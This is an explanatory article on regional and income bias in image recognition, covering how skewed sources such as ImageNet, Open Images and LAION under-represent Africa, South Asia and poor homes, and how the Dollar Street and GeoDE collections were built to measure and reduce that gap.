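# Geographically diverse image collections as a remedy for regional bias in computer vision

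## What is regional bias in computer vision?

Regional bias in computer vision is the tendency of systems that recognise what is in a photograph to make more mistakes on pictures from some parts of the world than on pictures from others. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) compares the labels that six systems gave to two photographs of soap. One photograph came from a home in Nepal living on about $288 a month and the other from a home in Britain living on about $1,890, both adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and a smaller firm called Clarifai, and the sixth was a research model. For the Nepali soap, all six lists of labels began with "food", and Microsoft's went on to cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. None of the commercial services returned the bare word "soap" for the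 British photograph, but several came much closer. Microsoft's and Amazon's lists included "sink", Google's had "bathroom accessory", and IBM's had "toiletry" and "soap dispenser". These two photographs were picked from a test on more than 20,000 to illustrate the problem, and they cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

Companies build this kind of recognition into image search, software that sorts photo albums, and aids for people with impaired sight. In the first two, a wrong label is mostly a nuisance, as when the Nepali soap turns up under "food" or a search for soap misses it. Blind users have more at stake. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. They used it to identify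 medicines, confirm dosages and check whether food was safe to eat. Blind and low-vision users often cannot check the app's answer by looking again. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) asked 12 of them to photograph household products with a recognition app and say when it was wrong, and on average they caught about half of its errors. Neither study compared regions, but if an app makes more errors in Nepali homes than in British ones, blind users in Nepal would probably miss more errors too.

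Recognition systems have changed a great deal since DeVries and colleagues' 2019 test, but *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) still describes vision models as less accurate on images from lower-income regions.

### How a system learns to label photographs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a list its developers fixed in advance. During training, the program receives a photograph that a person has already labeled and computes a score for every label on the list. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct label would score a little higher next time. Repeating this many times across a million photographs produces a model. Nobody writes a rule for what soap looks like, so the model relies on whatever regularities in the training photographs helped it score well, and these can include the background. If soap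 in those photographs nearly always sits beside a white basin, the model learns to use a white basin as evidence of soap.

Researchers test the model on photographs they held back from training, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring label, while top-5 accuracy counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the five highest. For the British soap, IBM's first label was "gas tank" and its fifth was "soap dispenser", so if "soap dispenser" is accepted as correct, the answer is wrong on top-1 and right on top-5.

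A benchmark is a fixed test set that many teams use to compare scores. The best known in image recognition is ImageNet, which is also used as training data. Its usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled images. A benchmark score holds for photographs like those in the benchmark. Domain shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on. Benchmarks can fail to reveal a domain shift because the training and test photographs often come from the same source. If that source has almost no photographs of soap from Nepali homes, the model doesn't learn to recognise such soap, and the test doesn't reveal the failure.

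Vision-language models do not use the fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), made the approach popular. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a piece of text. It was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and multiplies every image vector with every caption vector to get a similarity score for each combination. Training raises the scores of images with their own captions and lowers the rest.

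Labelling a new photograph then takes no further training. The user writes the candidate labels as short captions ("a photo of a sink", "a photo of a cake"), the model turns each caption into a vector, and the photograph gets the label whose vector has the highest similarity score with it. This is called zero-shot classification. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's plain-language summary, the practical advantage is that the user only has to supply the names of the categories. The term "zero-shot" can mislead, because a model that has not been trained on that list of labels may well have been trained on thousands of captions that mention soap, and its results can depend on whose soap the pictures showed.

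Pretraining is the large first round of training, which for CLIP used web images. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set, usually one closer to the intended task. Last-layer training, a variant that takes less computation, changes only the final step, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a label. All of this requires access to the model's weights. As *Seeing Is Locating* points out, closed commercial models do not provide that access, so a customer who finds a regional bias in one can report it but cannot retrain the model to correct it.

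### The regional gap

The regional gap is the difference in accuracy between the region a model serves best and the region it serves worst, in percentage points. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, call the same quantity geographic disparity. If P₁ to Pₖ are a model's accuracies in k regions, then

gap = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| over all pairs of regions i and j.

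The groups can be income brackets instead of regions. *SigLIP 2* (2025), Google's report on the vision-language model of that name, splits the test photographs by household income and gives the largest difference in zero-shot accuracy between any two income levels.

Suppose a test set holds 900 photographs from region A and 100 from region B, and a model correctly labels 855 of the first group and 60 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but its accuracy is 95% in region A and 60% in region B, a gap of 35 points. The overall figure is high because 90% of the photographs come from the region where the model does well. With 500 photographs from each region and the same accuracy in each, the model would score 77.5%.

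The table sets this model beside three others that might replace it.

| Model | Right in A (of 900) | Right in B (of 100) | Overall accuracy | Regional gap | Error rate in B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 91.5% | 35 points | 8 times |
| Better in both regions | 891 (99%) | 80 (80%) | 97.1% | 19 points | 20 times |
| Worse in A, unchanged in B | 630 (70%) | 60 (60%) | 69.0% | 10 points | 1.3 times |
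| Worse in both regions | 585 (65%) | 55 (55%) | 64.0% | 10 points | 1.3 times |

For the model that improves in both regions, the accuracy gap falls from 35 points to 19, so an author could write that regional bias has nearly halved. Another author could compare errors instead. The original model got 5% of A's photographs and 40% of B's wrong, a ratio of eight, while the improved one gets 1% and 20% wrong, a ratio of twenty. By that measure, bias has more than doubled. Both calculations are correct, and people in B are better off than before. A "35% drop in accuracy" from 95% is also ambiguous, because it could mean a fall of 35 percentage points, to 60%, or a fall of 35% of 95, to about 62%.

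The other two replacement models have much smaller gaps, but neither is a good choice. One narrowed its gap to 10 points only by failing more often in A, with no gain for people in B. The other has the same 10-point gap but does worse everywhere, including in B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that many standard methods for making image classifiers fairer lowered accuracy for every group, and lowered it most for the group that had been doing best. It recommends reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group, which is 60%, 80%, 60% and 55% for the four models in the table. Ranking the models by that number gives a sensible order for B.

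The gap depends only on the best and worst regions, so a model that fails one region out of six can have the same gap as a model that fails five. It also depends on how finely the researchers divide the world. A region's accuracy is a weighted average of its countries' accuracies, so the best country in a test does at least as well as the best region, and the worst country does no better than the worst region. Splitting regions into countries can therefore only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Small groups also make scores noisier. With only 100 photographs from B, chance in the choice of pictures could easily shift B's score by five points either way. A gap between continents is therefore not directly comparable to a gap between countries, even for the same model on the same photographs.

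### What varies from place to place

One difference between regions is which objects appear in photographs. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) compared web photographs from the United States and Asia and found baseball stadiums more common in the American ones, and monasteries and outdoor markets more common in the Asian ones. A model tends to recognize an object poorly when its training data contains few examples of it. Its list of labels may also omit some things, such as a festival or a style of clothing that has no English name.

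Then the same object can look different. Kalluri and colleagues give castles and candles as examples, and DeVries and colleagues put the trouble with dish soap down to this. The surroundings count too. A toothbrush is harder to recognise in a home without a bathroom if the model has learned to expect a bathroom around it. GeoNet sets these differences out as a product of probabilities:

P(image, label) = P(surroundings | label) × P(object's appearance | label) × P(label).

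The first factor describes what tends to surround a given kind of thing, the second how a thing of that kind looks, and the third how common that kind is. A change in any of them between regions is a domain shift. The formula assumes, as a stated simplification, that once the label is known, the object's appearance carries no information about its surroundings. This probably doesn't hold in real kitchens, where an expensive stove tends to stand in an expensive kitchen.

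The formula also assumes that a label means the same thing everywhere, which is often untrue. In the collection that supplied the soap pictures, "refrigerator" can refer to pots that poor households use to keep things cool. Harvard SEAS (2023), the university's engineering school, describes how a photograph of a hand in the same collection might have two labels, "hand palm" and "toothbrush", because in some homes people brush their teeth with their hands. A model that answers "hand" is correct, but it is marked wrong if the test counts the picture as a toothbrush. People also differ in how specifically they name things. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, noticed that English speakers called a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, simply an "instrument", and they expect that Japanese speakers would use the exact word.

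A single figure for the regional gap mixes all of this together, even though different parts of the gap may need different fixes. More photographs of Nepali soap might well teach a model what it looks like, but for the hand, it may make more sense to change the label or the scoring.

### Two uses for a diverse collection

Several groups have responded to regional bias by collecting photographs from places that the usual sources neglect. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) presents 38,479 pictures of everyday household items from 63 countries for use in machine learning, and records the income of each home. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken by paid contributors in six world regions. For MaRVL, by Liu and colleagues, native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese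 chose photographs typical of their cultures. The photographs are paired with sentences in those languages, and a model has to decide whether each sentence is true of its pictures.

Researchers can use a collection like these to test a finished model, splitting the results by region or income to measure the gap in performance. Testing doesn't change the model, so reducing the gap takes a further step, such as training the model on the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues used GeoDE for both testing and training, whereas *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024) notes that MaRVL is only a test.

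Testing a model for regional bias and training it to reduce that bias place different demands on an image collection. For testing, researchers need to know where each photograph came from so they can compare results by region, and they need enough photographs from each region for a steady score. A few thousand may be enough. Training doesn't require locations but generally takes far more images, and even GeoDE is tiny next to the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Because a model may get a photograph right from memory if it was trained on it, researchers who want to use one collection both to train a model and to measure its regional gap have to set part of the collection aside for testing first.

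## What do the standard image collections leave out?

ImageNet, COCO and Open Images do not record where their photographs come from, so researchers have had to work out the countries from indirect clues. COCO is a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Open Images, which Google published in 2016, is a list of links to about 9 million freely licensed photographs.

### Where the photographs come from

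Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, used text, context and data attached to each image's web address to guess its country. This worked for roughly 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. Just over 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. The team could place a smaller part of the full 2011 version of ImageNet, which has 14 million images. About 45% of that part came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

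Shankar and colleagues warn that the 2 million photographs they placed may not be typical of the 7 million they could not. By a rough calculation, even if the unplaced photographs followed world population exactly, which is very unlikely, the United States would still supply about 10% of Open Images, more than twice its share of the world's people. India would supply about 14%, not far below its real share of about 18%. The finding that the United States is overrepresented is therefore fairly safe, but the finding that India is underrepresented depends on the unplaced photographs being similar to the placed ones.

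A second method gives a similar result. DeVries and colleagues retrieved photo locations from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied all of COCO and many of the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images. They drew density maps of the three collections and compared them with a map of world population. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia are crowded on the population map but thinly covered on the other three. The maps leave out every picture that did not come from Flickr.

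The uneven supply of photographs on Flickr probably explains much of this gap. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the site for the names of 54 African countries and four European countries, each similar in population to one of the African countries. Switzerland and Sierra Leone each have between 8 and 9 million people, but the search found 129,518 photographs with map coordinates for Switzerland and 7,303 for Sierra Leone, about 18 to one.

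The shortage is worse for household objects. Paid annotators labelled a sample of the photographs and marked about 90% of those from both Africa and Europe as public scenes. If that holds for Sierra Leone, only about 700 of its 7,303 photographs show a home. About 80% of the African photographs also carry an "all rights reserved" licence, which would leave a dataset builder perhaps 140 freely usable photographs of Sierra Leonean homes in which to find stoves, soap, beds and toothbrushes.

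Visitors also take many of the photographs that do exist. Naggita and colleagues compared each picture's location with the home country in the photographer's profile, using 2,000 pictures per country. Foreigners took 169% more of the pictures than locals in Sierra Leone and 31% fewer in Switzerland. Across all the photographs, foreigners took more than locals in both countries, 329% more in Sierra Leone and 39% more in Switzerland. Profiles are an imperfect guide, since a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and takes photographs on a family visit home counts as a foreigner.

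Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with different evidence in *REVISE*. Their program of the same name searches image sets for lopsided patterns, and they ran it on sets including YFCC100M, a very large Flickr collection. The United States dominates that collection and Africa is sparse. The program guessed whether photographers were local from the language and content of their pictures' tags. By that test, visitors took most of the photographs in about 47% of the 196 countries, though the test could easily mistake an Ethiopian who tags in English for a tourist. Wang and colleagues also used a model to compare the tourists' pictures with the locals' and found no notable difference in how they looked, so it is uncertain how much harm the visitors' pictures do.

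The same program showed that 58% of the COCO images of people with darker skin come from North America and Europe. A collection can therefore include many darker-skinned people and still show little of how people live in Africa or South Asia.

### How ImageNet got its classes

Adding photographs from more countries would not help with things for which a collection has no class. Liu and colleagues, who made MaRVL, argue that each of the three steps in building ImageNet narrowed what it covers.

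ImageNet's makers first chose its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that groups words with the same meaning into entries called synsets and arranges these from general to specific. They took 12 branches of WordNet, containing 5,247 synsets, and preferred the more specific ones. The 1,000 classes of the usual version were originally drawn at random from these synsets, though the organisers later replaced 411 of them. Because the branches contained many specific entries, so did the draw, and 147 of the 1,000 classes are kinds of dog.

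Liu and colleagues tested how far ImageNet's class names are from ordinary speech. Where ImageNet has "Blenheim spaniel", for example, most people would say "dog". For 447 classes, they compared ImageNet's labels with the names people gave to the corresponding pictures, counting how many steps each lies below the top of WordNet's hierarchy. The average was 10.61 steps for ImageNet's labels and 8.92 for people's names.

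How specifically people name things in everyday life can differ between cultures. Liu and colleagues cite research in which Tzeltal Mayans named a vine more precisely than American undergraduates did. A list of image categories that distinguishes more kinds of dogs than most people do may therefore still have too few plant categories for some of them.

Liu and colleagues tested how widely known the 1,000 classes are by matching each one by hand to its Wikipedia page and counting the languages in which that page exists. Most classes had pages in 30 or fewer languages, and most of those languages come from Europe and Asia. The test is crude because the count partly measures how many volunteers write in a language, and a small Wikipedia lacks pages on many things its readers see every day.

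Shankar and colleagues gave workers in Hyderabad, India, a set of labels and asked them to find matching pictures from a community they identified with. The workers had trouble finding any for some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America".

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so it cannot have a class for anything WordNet lacks. When Liu and colleagues asked speakers of five languages to name things common in their cultures, 21.1% of the final list had no entry in WordNet. The share ranged from 8.0% for Swahili to 30.2% for Tamil. The missing entries included *dosa*, a South Indian pancake, *siheyuan*, a Chinese courtyard house, and *yağlı güreş*, Turkish oil wrestling. The instructions asked for things specific to each culture, so a random list of everyday things would probably overlap more with WordNet.

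The second step was to find candidate pictures by typing the class names into Flickr and other search engines. Most of the queries were in English, with a smaller, unspecified number in Spanish, Dutch, Italian and Mandarin Chinese. A search in English mostly finds pictures tagged or described in English. An Indian family's wedding photographs with Hindi tags would not come up for "wedding", even if they were on the same site.

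DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr using English nouns and their Hindi translations, and the two sets of results looked clearly different. They show selected examples and do not measure the difference, so the test supports the idea that search language skews image collections but does not show how much of ImageNet's skew it caused.

Searches can also return the wrong pictures within a single language, because one word can have several meanings. Wang and colleagues found that pictures in YFCC100M tagged "dish" tend to show food if they come from Eastern Asia, while those from elsewhere more often show a plate or a satellite dish. When Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for "Chad", 55% of the pictures with coordinates came from the United States and 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

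Naggita and colleagues found that internet use and population made a measurable difference to the number of located photographs from African countries, but having English as an official language did not. So English probably isn't the main reason that some countries have so few pictures to find. However, the searches used English country names, so they could have missed pictures tagged only in Arabic or Amharic.

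The third step was to remove unsuitable pictures. By one estimate, only about 10% of search results were good enough to keep, so ImageNet's makers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its class. They discarded pictures on which the workers disagreed. For example, a search for "bed" might have found a charpai, a bed with a woven surface that is common in South Asia, but the picture would have been discarded if only one worker recognised it. Liu and colleagues suggest that pictures may have been lost this way but don't count them. They found no information on the workers' languages or countries.

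### Household objects without a label

A class list written mainly from English words should be weakest on objects from homes that few English speakers have seen. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) checked this for seven image sets. The atlas catalogues 288 household objects from the photographs in Dollar Street, sorted by what people use them for. One model described each photograph, a second picked out the object's name, and the team corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. They then searched the seven sets' label lists for the names of the 100 objects that came up least often, allowing for small differences in spelling.

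| Image set | Labels on its list | Of the 100 objects, how many have a label |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M (list of artifacts) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

LVIS is another standard image collection with labeled objects. Thirty-four of the objects appear on none of the lists, and another 33 appear on only one.

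The length of each collection's label list explains much of the pattern. Open Images has by far the longest list and matches by far the most names. GeoDE has only 40 labels, so it could not have matched more than 40 objects. Its score of zero does not show whether its images of stoves or chairs come from a wide enough range of places.

The 34 absent objects include the charpai, the clay pot, the stone stove, tooth powder and a bamboo enclosure for bathing, but also the LED light, the laundry pod, the panty liner and shaving foam. "Rare" here means rare among Dollar Street's photographs, and the list of 100 rare objects includes a van and a river used for bathing. The label lists therefore have gaps for both rich and poor households, and "34% missing" is not the share of poor people's belongings that the sets leave out.

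Some of the misses are only a matter of wording, and Nwatu and colleagues point out several themselves. "Fragrance" failed to match where "perfume" might have succeeded, and a list that included "stove" was not counted as covering charcoal, clay and stone stoves. Whether the stove example is a real gap depends on the purpose. The label "stove" may be enough for a search engine, but an app that warns a blind user about smoke would need to identify the stove as one that burns charcoal.

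The table is based only on the words in each collection's label list, so an object missing from a list may still appear in the pictures. The Dollar Street row shows this most clearly. All 100 objects came from Dollar Street's own photographs, but its list names only five of them because the others have broader labels. A straw mat that somebody sleeps on, for example, is labeled "bed". Similarly, a model trained on ImageNet may have seen clay pots in the background of pictures labeled as something else. A collection can also list "yurt" but hold only pictures from tourist camps.

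### Sets collected from the whole web

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captions, so WordNet's gaps do not limit them directly. Their training sets are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than the commonly used version of ImageNet. LAION and DataComp, two of the best-known public sets, draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They can include a picture of a dosa if someone has posted one online with a usable caption.

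Even very large image collections remain geographically uneven. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three sets with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en (the English part of a cleaned-up LAION), DataComp1B, and Google's CC12M. They chose 20 common words, such as "house", "kitchen", "road" and "flag", and sampled up to a million captions for each word from each set. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out any place name in a caption, looked up similar names in a geographical database, and chose a country, using context to tell Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the thing named. On 5,000 LAION captions labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries, and 91% of its answers were right.

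Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, Britain or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries. The number of images from a country was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Some countries have far more houses or beaches than others, so an equal share of images for each would be an odd target. Basu and colleagues therefore compared Re-LAION2B-en with real-world statistics for eight of the 20 words. For 47.5% of countries, the share of house images was less than two-thirds of the country's actual share of houses.

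A country with more pictures in a collection does not always have more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en, but its pictures are mostly of mountains, bridges and scenic views, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of subjects.

Other audits disagree about which country comes first. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) counted captions containing a country's name or adjective in an earlier LAION set of 400 million image-caption pairs. China came first with about 1.78 million, followed by France and the United States, while Britain came eleventh. The ranking probably reflects matching words without context. "China" can also mean porcelain, "French" appears in "French doors" and "French bulldog", and Americans writing captions about things at home have little reason to write "American". Only 23% of the images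 matched to "China" showed a person, against 36% for the United States, which is consistent with many of the "China" images showing porcelain.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, also matched captions to a fixed list of names, but their list adds capitals and some other large cities. They found that 13.55% of the placeable captions in DataComp1B referred to the United States. This is hard to reconcile with 48% for three English-speaking countries, the largest of which is the United States. Part of the difference must come from the captions, since Basu and colleagues looked at only 20 words. Another part probably comes from the list, which has only 294 city entries. "House for sale in Tulsa" would most likely match nothing on it, whereas Gemini could place the caption.

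The results for the other sets in Nayeem and Rafiei's audit also need care. Iceland has the largest share of CC12M at 10.24%, just ahead of the United States, and Nayeem and Rafiei suspect repeated content or a quirk of the collection. In RedCaps, which comes from Reddit, the American share is 21%, but Canada, China and Germany have only two matched captions each, so that figure must rest on a very small sample.

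The audits agree much more closely on which regions have the fewest images. Girrbach and colleagues also find that Africa, South America and South-East Asia have few images relative to their populations. In the five sets Nayeem and Rafiei studied, Europe, North America and Oceania account for 61% to 77% of the captions the researchers could match to a location, leaving at most 39% for Asia, Africa and South America combined. The shortage of African and South American images is therefore much better established than any particular figure for the United States.

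The language of the captions affects which regions a collection covers. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share rose from under 2% to 26.4% in the Spanish part of Re-LAION. Taking only English captions, as Re-LAION2B-en does by design, therefore leaves out many pictures already on the web. A country's wealth still matters, though. Nayeem and Rafiei compared English captions from Wikipedia with a balanced sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The United States' share fell from 20.0% to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the captions that could be linked to a location. Each of the four languages has many speakers in at least one rich country, so the sample could hardly have shown what Swahili or Bengali captions would add.

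All three audits count the places that captions mention, which may not be where people took the pictures. For example, "Moroccan-style lamp" can describe a lamp in Ohio. In Basu and colleagues' sample, between 55% and 58% of the English captions gave no usable location. In Re-LAION2B-en, the share without one is 20% for flags, 37% for houses, 83% for kitchens and 85% for living rooms. The audits therefore provide the least information about the indoor scenes that Dollar Street was made to show.

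## How were Dollar Street and GeoDE made?

Flickr has few photographs of stoves and toothbrushes from poor homes, so researchers who need such pictures have to commission them. Dollar Street sent photographers into people's homes, and GeoDE paid people in six regions to photograph the things around them using a phone app.

### Dollar Street's beginnings

Dollar Street started as a teaching tool. Gapminder, the Swedish foundation behind it, turns public statistics on global development into charts and free classroom material. Co-founder Anna Rosling Rönnlund spent 15 years on that work and found that good charts made worldwide trends clear but gave people little idea of everyday life at different incomes. Gapminder's *Dollar Street* describes her solution, which was to imagine the whole world living on one street, with the poorest household at the left end and the richest at the right. Visitors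 to the website can look into the homes along the street and compare household items such as toothbrushes.

In *A dream come true*, Rosling Rönnlund recalls that she and her husband, Ola Rosling, began taking photographs for Dollar Street in 1999, at her mother's house in Ludvika, Sweden, and with a family in the Dominican Republic. A grant from Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, then paid for visits to homes in Uganda, South Africa and Mozambique. The project then waited while Gapminder worked on the moving bubble charts it later sold to Google. A grant from the Swedish Postkod Foundation later paid for three years of steady collecting. According to Gapminder's *Everyone lives on Dollar Street*, the site opened in 2016 with more than 300 homes from 52 countries.

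### Finding families and photographing their homes

Gapminder recruited most of its photographers by advertising on international networking websites, and found others through colleagues and friends. It approached a few directly, including Moa Karlberg, who had already photographed food inequality. The photographers were a mix of professionals and volunteers.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report that Gapminder used demographic and health surveys of low- and middle-income countries to decide what kinds of household to look for. The photographers then approached families themselves, often with a "fixer", a local helper who gathered information about the family's consumption, income and way of life. Gapminder also sent professionals to isolated places, such as a village home in Myanmar.

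A photographer spent up to a day in each home, photographing items on a list, such as the family's toothbrushes and favourite shoes. The list once had up to 135 entries and later grew to 289. Gapminder then tagged each photograph with the home's country, region and income and with one or more topics. Topics describe what a thing is used for, so a picture of a hand used for brushing teeth could be tagged "toothbrush".

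These homes are not a random sample of households. Gapminder also invited members of the public to add homes and published a step-by-step guide. A family had to be within reach of a photographer and willing to let a stranger photograph its home, including the toilet. Dollar Street can therefore show that a certain kind of stove exists in Burundi, but not what share of Burundian homes have one.

### How Gapminder calculates income

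The income attached to each photograph is an estimate of the household's monthly consumption per "adult equivalent". Gapminder counts consumption instead of wages because many poor families produce part of what they use. For example, the total includes the value of rice that a family grows and eats.

Larger households share a roof, a stove and a lamp, so three people do not need three times as much as one. Gapminder's *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* adjusts for this by giving the head of the household a weight of 1, every other adult 0.5 and every child 0.3:

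consumption income = total monthly consumption ÷ (1 + 0.5 × other adults + 0.3 × children)

Two adults with four children, for example, have a combined weight of 2.7. If they consume $540 a month, Dollar Street lists them at $200, although they consume only $90 per person. A reader who compared the $200 with a per-person poverty line would think the family is much better off than it is.

Gapminder expresses the result in dollars adjusted for purchasing power using 2011 price comparisons, so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount everywhere.

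The formula's weak point is the information that goes into it. Families report their own figures to the photographer in a quick interview, whereas the World Bank's household surveys use trained interviewers and detailed questions. Gapminder advises taking the numbers "with a grain of salt" and says that in most cases the true income could easily be 25% higher or lower. It says the estimates are even less accurate for poor homes, where fewer transactions are formal.

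An error of that size hardly matters when comparing homes below $50 a month with homes above $3,500, but it matters more near the edges of an income group. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues divide the photographs into four such groups, the lowest of which ends at $200. A home listed at $180 could really be at $225 and belong in the next group.

Gapminder also corrects some incomes that look wrong by checking what the family owns in the photographs. A family with a car, for instance, cannot be listed below $240 a month. The corrected incomes depend partly on the pictures, so the corrections could create part of any link between income and a model's accuracy. The effect is probably small, because Gapminder corrected only some incomes.

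### The version for machine learning

DeVries and colleagues tested their six systems in 2019 on an early version of Dollar Street with 264 homes in 54 countries. They removed abstract classes such as "most loved item", which reduced the number of classes from 135 to 117.

The version of Dollar Street that most researchers now use comes from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that maintains shared tests and datasets for machine learning. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues described it in 2022. It has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. The images cover 289 topics, and the households' incomes range from $26.99 to $19,671 a month.

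The newer version has more homes than the old one, but Gaviria Rojas and colleagues removed entries with incomplete information. They also removed families whose consent predated newer privacy rules, such as the European Union's GDPR, and did not fully meet them. Some photographs from the 2019 test may therefore be missing.

The two teams also scored the systems differently. DeVries and colleagues asked people whether any of a system's first five labels matched the topic. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes, which left 21,536 images, and counted those classes as the correct answers. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because a difference between them could come from the homes, the topics or the scoring.

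The photographs are spread unevenly across countries. India has the most, with 4,704. Colombia is second with 2,322, ahead of the United States with 1,794 and China with 1,754. Serbia has more than Nigeria. Canada has only 45, and since an average home supplies about 95 images, these probably come from a single home. Australia has none. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues write that the rest of Oceania is missing too, but they count 94 images from Papua New Guinea, which they classify as part of Asia.

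The paper's regional totals contain a larger error. Its table of images per region lists 17,080 for the Americas and 7,702 for Asia, but its country counts add up to the reverse. The text also describes Asia as the largest region, so the table must have the two swapped. The totals for Africa (7,516) and Europe (6,181) match the country counts.

The images are spread much more evenly across incomes. Half come from homes at or below $685 a month. In income brackets that double in width ($100 to $200, $200 to $400 and so on), every bracket up to $6,400 has between about 3,900 and 6,000 images, and only homes above that are scarce. This makes Dollar Street better suited to comparing income groups than countries, since its 404 homes are only about six per country, too few for steady country scores.

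Dollar Street also has few images of most individual objects. Its largest topic, "visit", has 3,366 images, which show the visited home as a whole. Toilets have 844 images and toothbrushes 552, but the median topic has 110, fewer than two per country.

### How GeoDE's makers chose 40 classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted objects that look different in different parts of the world. Identifying them required a geographically diverse collection, which the team was still trying to build, so they searched for candidates in existing collections. They mostly used GeoYFCC, a set of Flickr photographs from 62 countries, along with Dollar Street.

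GeoYFCC has about 1,200 tags. After dropping the rarest, the team put the remaining 745 through three tests:

- They trained simple models to detect a tag, with and without photographs from a given region, and looked for tags that the models detected much less well in that region than elsewhere. This produced 277 tags, among them "footstool" and "chili".
- They trained a model to guess the region from photographs with a given tag. If it was right more than half the time, the tagged things probably looked different from region to region. This produced 223 tags, including "bowler hat" and "mountain bike".
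- They sorted each tag's photographs into clusters of similar pictures and measured how the regions were distributed over the clusters. This produced 75 tags, including "stove".

The lists overlapped and contained many unsuitable tags. The team removed tags that do not name objects, such as "arctic" and "descent", and wild animals that do not live in every region, such as the gnu. That left 265 tags, many of them variants of one another. The team merged "temple", "church", "mosque", "chapel" and "stupa" into "religious building", and "breakfast", "dinner" and "dessert" into "plate of food". The final 40 include hand soap, stove, spices, dustbin, front door, house, wheelbarrow and market stall.

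The team picked classes that vary from region to region, so the regional gap on GeoDE is probably larger than it would be for 40 objects picked at random. That is reasonable for a test meant to expose weaknesses, but the figure is not an estimate of the gap for objects in general.

GeoDE's selection also carries over a limit of ImageNet, whose category names come from WordNet. Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, built GeoYFCC by searching Flickr users' tags for those names. An object that WordNet lacks, such as the siheyuan, could only have reached GeoDE's shortlist through Dollar Street.

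### Six regions and 4,500 photographers

Ramaswamy and colleagues hired Appen, a company that recruits paid workers for data projects. They aimed for a similar number of photographs from each of six regions and concentrated on three or four countries in each. The image totals below are rounded sums of their published counts for each class.

| Region | Main countries | Images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
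| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 12,100 |
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 11,100 |
| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 10,600 |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 9,700 |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 9,600 |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 8,800 |

GeoDE has no photographs from South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live, so it cannot show how well a model does on Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi homes. It has none from the United States or Canada either. The choice of countries depended partly on where Appen already had workers. People elsewhere in a region could take part, but few did. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of how images differ from place to place, dropped every country with fewer than 1,000 GeoDE photographs and still kept 61,378 of the 61,940, from 19 countries. A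 GeoDE score for Africa therefore mostly reflects Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Dollar Street includes homes in Burundi, Malawi and Somalia, which are far poorer than any of those three countries.

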